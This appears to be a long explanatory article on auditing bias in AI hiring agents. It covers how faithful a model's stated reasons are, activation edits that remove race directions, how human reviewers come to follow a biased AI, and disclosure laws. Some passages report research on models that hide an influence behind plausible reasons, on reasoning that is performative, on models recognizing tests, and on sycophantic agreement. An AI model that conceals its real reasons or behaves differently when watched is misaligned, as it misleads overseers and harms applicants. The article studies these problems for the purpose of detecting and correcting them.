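If this worked for hiring, training a biased agent's explanations could make it report that it marks down certain colleges, and training its behavior could make it follow the published criteria. The company would want both. But Pres and colleagues tested rules about refusing requests and reports about biased coins, where an explanation can be short and exact. It is harder to write a rule for deciding whether a person's work history is impressive.

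Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a model's chain of thought directly. They added hints to test questions, such as a professor's opinion, and rewarded reasoning that let another model predict what the answer would be without the hint. To earn the reward, the model had to mention a hint that influenced its answer and not claim an influence when there was none. On one set of questions, training raised the share of influential hints that a monitor could detect in the reasoning from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. Telling a model to report hints worked much less well, and in Mehta's experiment it also produced many false reports.

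The training made the model more open about what influenced its answers, but no less easily influenced. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last donut and added that the answer was probably no. Before training, the model agreed and called the matter minor. After training, it still answered no, but wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally call it unacceptable, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

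The improvement was also narrow. When hints pointed toward an answer, training raised combined scores for catching real influences and avoiding false alarms by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. When Hase and Potts replaced the hints with more general changes to the questions, predictions improved by only about 2 points. For hints that pointed away from an answer, training raised the score only from 53 to 57 percent. That last result is discouraging because rejected applicants usually want to know what counted against them, although a note marking an answer as incorrect is very different from the name of a college.

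### Rewarding the appearance of fairness

These methods compare the explanation with the model's behavior. A vendor might instead simply reward an agent whenever reviewers think its explanation sounds fair. Suppose an agent marks down graduates of historically Black colleges and cites the college in more than half of its flipped decisions. Reviewers object to those explanations, so training makes them less frequent. The easiest way for the agent to score better is to write about forecasting instead, while rejecting the same people. A supervisor could then no longer find the bias by reading the explanations, and only a matched-pair test would reveal it.

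Plunkett and colleagues report that many researchers think it unsafe to train leading models directly on their chains of thought, because this could encourage deception. Hase and Potts train on them, but the reward depends on predicting what the model does, so concealing an influence lowers the score.

Models trained on accurate explanations can learn to copy their style better than their accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on detailed reports of what had caused the models' own strange responses, including the experiments that supported each conclusion. The trained models learned to write confident, specific explanations, but these were often wrong. The explanations helped weak predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. Similarly, a supervisor who is good at judging applicants might do worse after reading a detailed explanation than after reading only the file and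 the verdict.

Rewarding agreement can also produce explanations that are too vague to be wrong. Pres and colleagues found that their models often drifted toward the rule "be safe" for every situation. A hiring equivalent is "I choose the best-qualified applicant," which is consistent with almost any decision. To prevent this, they made the model state what it would refuse, what it would allow and under what conditions. They also scored the rules using several AI judges with different ethical outlooks, which would probably disagree about a vague rule. The training cases have to include both refusals and acceptances, because a vague rule looks as good as a precise one if the model never refuses anything. A vendor that trains an agent's explanations only on strong applicants would have the same problem.

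The company should ask the vendor what it rewarded when it trained the agent to explain itself. If the vendor rewarded reviewers' approval, better explanations are not evidence of better decisions. If the vendor checked the explanations against changed files, the company still needs to test them on attributes the training didn't cover.

### When written reasons deserve more trust

Reasons are more informative when the agent couldn't have made the decision without writing them. Hase and Potts cite a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues that states this idea in its title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. For example, a lending agent may have to add up income from three jobs, subtract existing payments and compare the result with a limit. If the agent can't do all of that before it starts writing, it has to use the figures it has written down,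 so changing one of them should change the decision.

A quick screening judgment is different because a model can read a résumé and answer "advance" or "reject" without writing anything, as the models in several of the hiring tests did. If it also writes a paragraph, that paragraph may have had little effect on the verdict. Hase and Potts found a related difference. When they used general changes to the questions, training improved predictions on tasks that apply a skill, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but not on a test that mainly required factual knowledge. They suggest that skill-based tasks are better suited to this kind of prediction.

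The company can find out which kind of task it has by running the same files with and without written reasoning. If the decisions differ little more than they usually vary by chance, the agent didn't need the reasoning to make them. The company can also edit a step, such as changing "her license is current" to "her license has expired," and let the agent continue from there. If the verdict stays the same, either the license didn't matter or the agent was relying on something other than what it wrote.

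A correct answer is weak evidence that the stated reasons are faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) divided models' reasoning into steps and worked out which earlier steps each one logically needed. They then measured how much the model also relied on other steps. In mathematics and in questions that combine several facts, reliance on these extra steps was only weakly or inconsistently related to wrong answers, but it was consistently higher when the model was less certain of its answer. In early tests, Mayne and colleagues similarly found that explanations were more useful for prediction when the model expressed more confidence.

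If the same is true of hiring, the reasons are least reliable for applicants near the pass mark, who are also most likely to be rejected because of a small bias. These applicants are unlikely to learn from the explanation that their case was close. Mayne and colleagues say they never saw an explanation disclose that the model might have answered differently on another run. The company can supply that information by running each file several times and reporting how often the applicant advanced.

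Mayne and colleagues compared short explanations written for users with full chains of thought from one family of models. The short explanations helped predictors more, even though the chains of thought were about five times as long. But chains of thought are more likely to mention a hint that changed the answer. A supervisor who wants to know what the agent generally looks for should therefore read the short explanation, and an investigator looking for an improper influence should also have the full chain.

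Even reasoning that the agent needs can start from a biased premise, such as "limited forecasting experience." The company can rely on the agent's reasons for sums, dates and licenses once it has checked them against the file. To test a judgment about experience, however, it has to change the name of the college and see whether the agent still makes the same judgment.

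## Look inside the model and remove what should not count

Matched pairs can show that the name of the accountant's college changes an agent's judgment of her experience, but not how. Anyone with a copy of the model can record its activations and look for signs of race in them. They can also edit the activations while the model runs, so that race has less effect on the verdict.

### How to find race in a list of numbers

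A language model processes text in stages called layers, and each layer turns every word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, each list has 2,048 numbers. Names that suggest a Black applicant may shift many of these numbers in a consistent pattern, even though there may be no single number for race. Researchers call such a pattern a direction because they treat the list as a point in space and the shift as a movement of that point.

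Suppose a model had only two numbers at some layer. The company runs many files with distinctively Black names and many with distinctively white ones, and the two groups average (8, 7) and (2, 3). It can then calculate the direction for race:

1. Subtract one average from the other, which gives (6, 4).
2. Divide each number by its standard deviation, which measures how much it usually varies. If these are 2 and 1, the result is (3, 4). This step keeps a number that varies widely for unrelated reasons from dominating.
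3. Divide by the length of the result, √(3² + 4²) = 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8).

The company finds a file's position along this direction by multiplying the file's first number by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then adding the results. The average for Black names is at 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 7 = 10.4, and the average for white names is at 3.6.

### Moving every file to the midpoint

In the study that found racial gaps with realistic prompts, Karvonen and Marks also used directions like this to reduce them. Their edit moves every file to the midpoint between the two groups:

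v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, v·u is the file's position along it, and b is the midpoint. In the example, b is (10.4 + 3.6)/2 = 7.

Say the accountant's résumé produces (9, 7) when it names her historically Black college and (6, 3) when it names a different college. The first version lies at 11, which is 4 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (6.6, 3.8). The second lies at 6, which is 1 below it, so the edit adds (0.6, 0.8) and also gets (6.6, 3.8). The next layer receives the same numbers for both versions.

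The match is exact only because these two versions differ purely along the direction for race. Real files would also differ in other ways, and the edit would not remove those differences.

Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and sex together, at every layer and for every piece of text. An edit in only one place could fail, because later layers might pick up the same clue from another part of the file.

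The researchers chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero could damage a model. In the example, zero is well below both groups' averages, so the later layers would receive numbers unlike those from ordinary files. When they tried zero on Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

### What the edit achieved and what it cost

Karvonen and Marks calculated the directions from short invented scenarios, then tested the edit on real résumés in four models whose weights anyone can download. The realistic prompts had produced racial gaps of up to 11 percentage points in these models. After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5.

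The edit also worked when the applicant's college was the only clue to their race, even though the researchers had found the direction using other clues, such as names. This suggests that the models represent race similarly whether they infer it from a name or a college.

The table shows two possible costs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last column covers the realistic hiring prompts.

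| Model | Points lost on MMLU | Change in share of applicants accepted, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.10 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.48 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.11 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.71 | +13.5 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias. That can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. If a model favors one of two equal groups by 12 points, about the largest gap in the study, raising the other group to the same level increases the average by only 6. Closing the gaps for both race and sex this way would add at most 12 points, and the gaps for sex were generally smaller. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient as well as less biased.

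An insurance company that used the edit would have to reset its pass mark. It would also need to check that the agent still picked good analysts, since MMLU doesn't test how well a model reads résumés.

### Edits that failed when the format changed

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models. In their admissions task, Gemma 2B accepted 62 percent of applicants with white names and 50 percent of otherwise identical applicants with Black names. Instructions didn't solve the problem. In a similar hiring task, Gemma's bias more than doubled when the model was told not to discriminate, and some other instructions made it reject everyone.

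Nguyen and Tan then trained software to find the part of the activations that carried race. Copying this part from one applicant's file to another's should change the decision as swapping the names would. For Gemma, the best match produced the expected decision in 85 percent of tests. They replaced that part of each applicant's activations with an average across four racial groups, which reduced their measure of Gemma's bias by 58 percent in admissions and 38 percent in hiring. In admissions, Gemma now accepted about 63 percent of Black applicants and 58 percent of white ones, reversing which group it accepted more often.

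An edit learned from admissions also worked for hiring, but it failed when the researchers put the same admissions facts in a bulleted list. Gemma's acceptance rate then fell from 41 percent to 4 percent. The measured bias fell too, but only because an evaluator that rejects nearly everyone has little room to discriminate. When the file stated the applicant's race outright, the edit did no better than crudely averaging all the activations at that layer.

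Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and deliberately took their directions from text unlike the résumés they would test. Their better results might come from larger models, editing every layer instead of one, or using simple averages. The two studies differ in all these ways, so we can't tell which mattered. The insurance company should repeat its matched-pair test on the edited agent whenever it changes the layout of its files, even if the wording stays the same.

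### What signs of race inside a model prove

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims that are easy to confuse. Applied to the accountant, they are:

- Software can work out her race from the activations.
- Changing those activations can change the verdict.
- The agent used her race when it rejected her.

The first two can be true when the third is false. For example, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with white names and 27.13 percent of those with Black names. It decided differently within only 22 pairs, favoring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

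Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two versions' activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. When the researchers added 40 times this difference to the activations of approved applications with white names at certain middle layers, the model rejected nearly all of them. Adding the difference between two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect. Subtracting the original difference from the activations of rejected applications with Black names produced few approvals.

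Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing decisions isn't enough, because fair decisions can hide a bias that someone could exploit. Their experiment shows that the model could use race to reject people, but not that it normally does. A real applicant's name shifts the activations by roughly one such difference, not 40, and a shift of that size hardly changed the decisions. Still, the result is another reason to retest after any change to the instructions.

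The midpoint edit is better evidence about ordinary decisions because it keeps each file's position within the range that real files cover. If the matched-pair test finds a gap and this edit removes it, race probably helped produce the gap. That conclusion is about many decisions taken together and doesn't prove that race decided the accountant's case.

AI judges have similar directions for other irrelevant cues. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied seven, including an answer's length, other reviewers' opinions of it and the author's stated social identity. In tests on three kinds of cue, adding the cue's direction to the activations for a neutral answer lowered its score, and subtracting the direction from the activations for an answer with the cue returned its score nearly to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

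Each kind of bias occupied three to five directions, so removing only one direction might leave some of the bias. Xu and colleagues also say they haven't shown that these directions are the only way the cues affect scores.

Their directions could help decide which cases people should review. A simple formula based on them predicted which scores an irrelevant cue would lower. Given one affected and one unaffected case from subjects not used to build it, the formula would pick out the affected one 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a language model given only the text. A school could use a formula like this to send suspect essay grades to a teacher.

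### Comparing the written reasoning with the activations

Researchers can also use activations to find out when a model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program that reads activations, to predict a model's final answer partway through its chain of thought. They compared the probe with another language model that read the same unfinished text and checked whether the text had reached an answer.

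On fairly easy questions that mostly required recalling facts, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe started out much less accurate and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader improved, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. The mismatch for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text can lag behind the probe even on hard questions.

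Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often switch from tentative guesses to a firm answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Later steps leave the probability of the answer unchanged. Ending the reasoning once the model had settled on an answer shortened it by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a more troubling case, in which the answer in a model's activations differed from the one its written steps worked out.

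Written reasoning can still help a model reach its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that models use the text they have written as a form of memory, which lets them do calculations they couldn't do in one pass. It also reports that models often follow several routes to an answer at once, including shortcuts. Boppana and colleagues found that when a model's written reasoning changed direction, the probe almost always detected large shifts in the same response.

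None of these studies tested decisions about applicants. Boppana and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with correct answers, and a judgment about someone's career may not have one. Screening a résumé is probably closer to their easy questions, since models can do it without writing out any reasoning. Karvonen and Marks report a tentative sign of the same problem in hiring. In an exploratory analysis, they found traces of race and sex in the later layers of models whose written reasoning mentioned neither. They drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

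A vendor could run the test on its own agent by training a probe to predict "advance" or "reject" after each sentence of the reasoning. If the probe can predict the accountant's rejection before the agent has written anything about forecasting, the paragraph on forecasting probably didn't decide her case. Her forecasting experience might still have affected the decision, because the agent had already read her résumé. An early decision makes the written reasons less useful as evidence, but it isn't a sign of bias.

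### Looking for attributes nobody named

Someone has to decide to look for race before they can find a direction for it in the model. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that favored formal writing or Spanish speakers, and an edit for race and sex wouldn't be designed to remove either preference.

A newer method starts without a list of attributes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. The descriptions can reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as sex or occupation.

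An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the writer as a native Russian speaker before it began its reply, and this led the researchers to faulty training data. An agent that reads cover letters could make the same kind of inference about an immigrant's native language.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention details that weren't in the text, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. The descriptions also leave things out, since the rebuilt activations captured only 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. They are too expensive to produce for every word of every application, but the company could have the vendor produce them for a sample of flipped pairs and look for a theme that appears in only one version of each pair. It could then test that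 theme with new matched pairs.

Researchers using the same tool have found signs that Claude sometimes recognizes when it is being tested. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports these signs on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding test, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. Nobody has shown that hiring agents do this, or that it would change their decisions. But an agent that recognizes a matched-pair test might be more careful than usual, so the test files should look like ordinary applications.

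### What the edit leaves unsettled

The edit requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on models they could download. A company that rents a commercial model would need the vendor to make the edit and provide the edited and unedited versions for testing. Karvonen and Marks also compared only Black with white applicants and men with women, so a vendor can't cite their results as evidence about age, disability or other racial groups.

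Even for race, the edit can leave a difference between the groups. In the two-number example, it moves their averages from (8, 7) and (2, 3) to about (6.0, 4.3) and (4.0, 5.7). Both averages now lie at 7 along the direction, but they still differ, and a later layer could respond to that difference. It remains because dividing by the standard deviations tilted the direction away from the line between the averages. Other methods make the averages identical, but Karvonen and Marks note that these are hard to apply to current language models. Identical averages wouldn't guarantee that every difference is gone either, since two groups can have the same average and still form different patterns.

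Failing to find race inside a model also proves little. Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. They found no feature for race, though they had reversed the same model's decisions by adding racial differences. So a vendor that reports finding no race feature in its agent has not shown that the agent ignores race.

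Removing a bias from a judge doesn't guarantee that its judgments will improve. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the direction for length from AI judges, the judges stopped favoring longer answers but agreed with people no more often than before. The judges' activations sometimes contained better information than their verdicts reflected. On a test where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 judges matched people's choices 46 percent of the time, while a probe trained on the same judges' activations reached 85 percent. But probes gave no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against set criteria, which is closer to how the insurance company wants its agent to rate applicants.

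The edit also can't show whether the remaining criteria are fair. An agent that subtracts points for career gaps could ignore sex and still reject far more women than men, as the simple scoring rule did. Hiding race can do harm, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' hypothetical case of biased recommendation letters.

The edit might not help the accountant either. If the company's agent favors historically Black colleges, as the models that Karvonen and Marks tested did, the edit would lower her chances. She might still have a good complaint if the agent undervalued her forecasting work, but to find out, the company would have to compare the agent's ratings with how well analysts do the job.

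## See what reviewers, applicants and courts can do with the reasons

Few people who deal with the agent will see its activations. The managers who approve its recommendations, the accountant it rejected and a court that hears her complaint will mostly have a score, some written reasons and perhaps a log. From these, a manager has to decide whether to overrule the agent, the accountant whether to object, and the court whether the company broke the law.

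### Whether managers overrule a biased agent

Companies often respond to worries about biased software by having a person make the final decision. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes researcher Kyra Wilson on a survey in which 80 percent of organizations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants from the software's bias only if the reviewers resist it.

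Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Participants first chose without AI, then did three more rounds with simulated AI recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was as strong as one the researchers had measured in real language models. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

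Participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so they had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they chose both white candidates for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favored white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
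| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the bias toward white candidates was severe, participants picked about 95 percent of the qualified white candidates and 55 percent of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. These participants showed no preference when they chose alone.

The experiment made it easy to follow the AI's advice, because the candidates were equally good and participants lost nothing by accepting it. Anyone who accepted both severe recommendations automatically favored the recommended group. Managers who know the job might overrule advice that is plainly wrong. But a small bias matters most when candidates are close in quality, which is also when a manager has the least reason to disagree.

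Some participants said the AI's recommendations weren't important to them, but this distrust only partly protected them from its bias. Their choices shifted by 4 points on average when the severe bias matched the common stereotype, favoring white men for well-paid jobs and other men for badly paid ones, but by 49 points when it went the other way. Wilson summarized the results by saying, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

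This is worrying because language models' biases often aren't the ones people expect. A manager who watches only for bias against Black and female applicants could miss a bias in their favor.

Wilson and colleagues also had participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before seeing the résumés. Choices that went against the stereotype appeared to rise by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. A company shouldn't rely on such a test to protect applicants.

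### Whether explanations help managers notice bias

The participants in that experiment saw recommendations without reasons. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested the effect of adding explanations. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay, an impact ratio of 0.67.

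Some participants saw files that listed each applicant's gender, which the model used directly. Others saw files that listed a college instead, and the model marked down women's colleges. Some in each group also saw a chart of how much each item in the file had raised or lowered the prediction.

After the first round, participants learned that the model had failed the four-fifths benchmark. Some of those whose files listed colleges also learned which colleges had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

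| What participants received | When the model used gender | When the model used college |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | They noticed the unfairness more, but approved fewer women | They noticed it no more, and approved fewer women |
| The benchmark result alone | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| The benchmark result and the colleges' link to gender | Not tested | They noticed the unfairness more, but decided no more fairly |
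| Explanations and disclosures together | They approved more women, but the impact ratio didn't clearly improve | They noticed the unfairness more and decided more fairly |

Explanations alone made decisions less fair, even when people could see that the model was using gender. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalize the model's predictions instead of challenging them. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people kept making less fair decisions after the researchers removed the predictions and explanations.

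When the model used applicants' colleges, people made fairer decisions only after receiving both explanations and disclosures. The explanations showed which item had lowered a woman's chances, and the disclosures showed why that was a problem. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because people always received the disclosures after they had completed one round.

An insurance company would probably get worse results from its agent's written reasons than from the charts, which came from a simple model and accurately showed how much weight it gave each item. An agent may not mention the college at all in its reasons, in which case the manager would have nothing to connect with a test result.

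People who saw explanations also predicted repayment more accurately, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often. A lender that judged its loan officers only on accuracy would therefore reward them for following this bias, even though marking applicants down for being women is illegal.

Explanations that highlight gender can also lead people to overrule an AI's correct decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people predict occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. According to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender instead of information relevant to the job, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

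This could be a problem for an agent that openly mentions race. The mention would make a manager suspicious but wouldn't show whether race had changed that particular decision. The manager might then overrule sound decisions and leave the biased ones alone.

### When explanations work better

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* is more optimistic. It argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and reports situations where explanations made them less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. If that is right, the company should make the agent's reasons quick to check. A manager can compare "her license expired in March" with the licensing board's record in a minute. Checking "her forecasting experience is limited" means reading the whole file and comparing it with other applicants', which is most of the work the agent was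 supposed to save.

One recent experiment offers weak evidence that telling people about an AI's bias makes them fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. For each participant, they measured the gap between the shares of Black and white prisoners denied parole. The average gap was 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with recommendations and 14 with the chart added.

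However, participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and gaps caused by chance shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone who tossed a coin for every prisoner would produce average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points. The results for sex follow a similar pattern. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. Still, the study's results are so close to those from coin tosses that they don't show the chart made anyone fairer.

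### What explanations do to applicants' sense of fairness

Applicants don't make the decision, so researchers usually ask them how fair the process seems. *Who Made That Decision and Why? (2024)* describes an online experiment about a personnel decision made by either a person or an AI. Participants thought the AI's decisions were less fair and harder to understand, but some kinds of explanation narrowed or eliminated this difference. These explanations described similar cases, showed what would have changed the result, or cited a certification.

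In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 267 people judged a loan approval process. Explanations made them feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected their perceptions. So the company may do little to improve applicants' view of the process by announcing that a manager reviews every case, and more by offering them a real appeal.

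Explanations may help least with rejected applicants. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* cites earlier work in which explanations helped people understand an unfavorable decision but hardly changed how fair it seemed. It also describes other studies in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favor.

None of these results shows that applicants can tell a fair process from an unfair one. Goyal and colleagues tested this more directly, though their participants reviewed applications instead of submitting them. When the model penalized women's colleges, explanations alone didn't make participants rate it as less fair, even though they could see ten applicants and how each applicant's college had affected the prediction.

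The accountant sees only her own application. A biased agent and an unbiased one could send her the same sensible paragraph about forecasting, and she would probably find both equally fair. So the company can't use a survey showing that applicants are satisfied as evidence that its agent is unbiased. It also shouldn't dismiss a complaint just because the applicant received a good explanation.

### What an applicant needs to contest a decision

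Reasons are most useful to the accountant when they contain a factual mistake. She knows her own history better than anyone at the company, so she may catch mistakes that a manager would miss. To find one and have it corrected, she needs:

- the ratings, the résumé lines the agent quoted and the pass mark
- the information the agent found elsewhere, including its sources
- a reviewer who can change the result

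The reviewer should judge the corrected file before seeing the agent's score. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this order, but their participants showed no clear preference for either group when they saw no recommendations.

Bias is harder to contest, because the reasons may all be true and the accountant can't rerun the agent herself. She needs the company or an outside investigator to run her file many times with different colleges. She also needs the job's pass rates by race, because a rule that never mentions race may still shut out more Black applicants.

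Hannah Louise Smith, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, makes a similar point about public benefits in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* (2025). She argues that a government can meet formal transparency requirements by explaining why it denied someone's application, while leaving biased data and commercial interests hidden. She adds that many people don't know their rights, let alone when someone has violated them. A company that waits for complaints will therefore miss most of the people its agent has treated unfairly.

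### What Colorado will make companies disclose

Laws differ in whether they make companies disclose reasons, test results or neither. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires notices and a chance for review. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, in areas including hiring, lending and education. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, to replace a 2024 AI law. At the time, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law.

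The law covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, for example by scoring or ranking applicants, so it would usually cover an agent that advises managers. Its exemption for insurers applies to the business of insurance, not to hiring, so the insurance company would have to comply when it recruits in Colorado.

The company must tell applicants that it uses the agent. If it rejects one of them, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the agent's part in it. It must also explain how to find out the agent's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used. The company might write, "Our software scored your application 61 out of 100, and we interviewed people who scored at least 70." That could satisfy the requirement to describe the decision without giving any reason for the score. The 2024 law would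 have required companies to state their reasons.

Applicants have a legal right to have factual errors corrected, but it doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. The accountant could correct the number of years she has worked, but she might not be able to make the company correct "limited forecasting experience," which it could call an opinion.

She can also ask for human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and access to the main factors behind the agent's output. The reviewer must also consider the original evidence and not simply accept the agent's answer. These are good requirements, but a manager could meet all the formal ones and still follow the agent almost every time. The company should record how often reviews change the result. If they almost never do, it can test whether reviewers notice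 the errors in files it knows the agent got wrong.

The law also exempts some tools that only summarize files for people to read. Suppose the company removed the agent's score and kept its written summary. The phrase "limited forecasting experience" in that summary could still lead a manager to reject the accountant. A regulator might treat the phrase as an inference that influenced the decision, which would bring the tool back under the law. But the company could argue that the agent had only organized her file.

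The disclosure rules don't require matched-pair tests or impact ratios. The company must keep records for at least three years. The law gives version numbers as an example of those records but doesn't expressly require a working copy of the old model, so an investigator could learn which version rejected the accountant and still be unable to run it.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027, which may clarify what the notices must contain. The campaign group EPIC points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it. Before suing over a violation that can be fixed, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix it. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination laws, and under the new law using AI is no defense.

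### Laws that require accurate reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific main reasons for a denial. Under the Act's implementing regulation, a lender can't just say that someone failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant.

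A plausible paragraph from a language model doesn't meet that standard by itself. If religion made the difference in the earlier loan example, a notice that gave only the applicant's debt-to-income ratio would leave out one of the main reasons. A lender with a readable scoring rule can take the reasons straight from the rule, but a lender that uses an agent has to show by testing that the factors in its notices affect its decisions and that no important factor is missing.

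The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court said she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed the information was a trade secret, it had to give it to the regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

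The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The insurance company could produce one by rerunning the agent, and an investigator could check it. But the company could still choose an accurate explanation that doesn't mention the accountant's college.

The ruling also has limited reach. As Smith notes, the EU's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might avoid them by having a manager approve each result. The Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A company whose managers nearly always follow the agent could face the same argument.

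Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if it wasn't fully automated. The right covers many high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education, when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so companies and applicants will need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

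An agent's stated reasons could help a company describe the main elements of a decision, but Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to a matched-pair test. Both European rights are more useful for finding out how a decision was supposed to be made than for proving discrimination.

### New York's audits and the hiring lawsuits

New York City takes the opposite approach. Employers there may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit that includes impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and tell candidates in advance that they use the tool. They don't have to tell applicants why they were rejected, and the agent's stated reasons can't substitute for the audit.

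The city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule other conclusions. A company could say that its managers treat the score as one factor among several and conclude that it needs no audit. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that a biased score could still bias those managers' choices. The law also doesn't require employers to stop using a tool with a bad ratio, and a tool can pass overall while treating one group badly in particular jobs.

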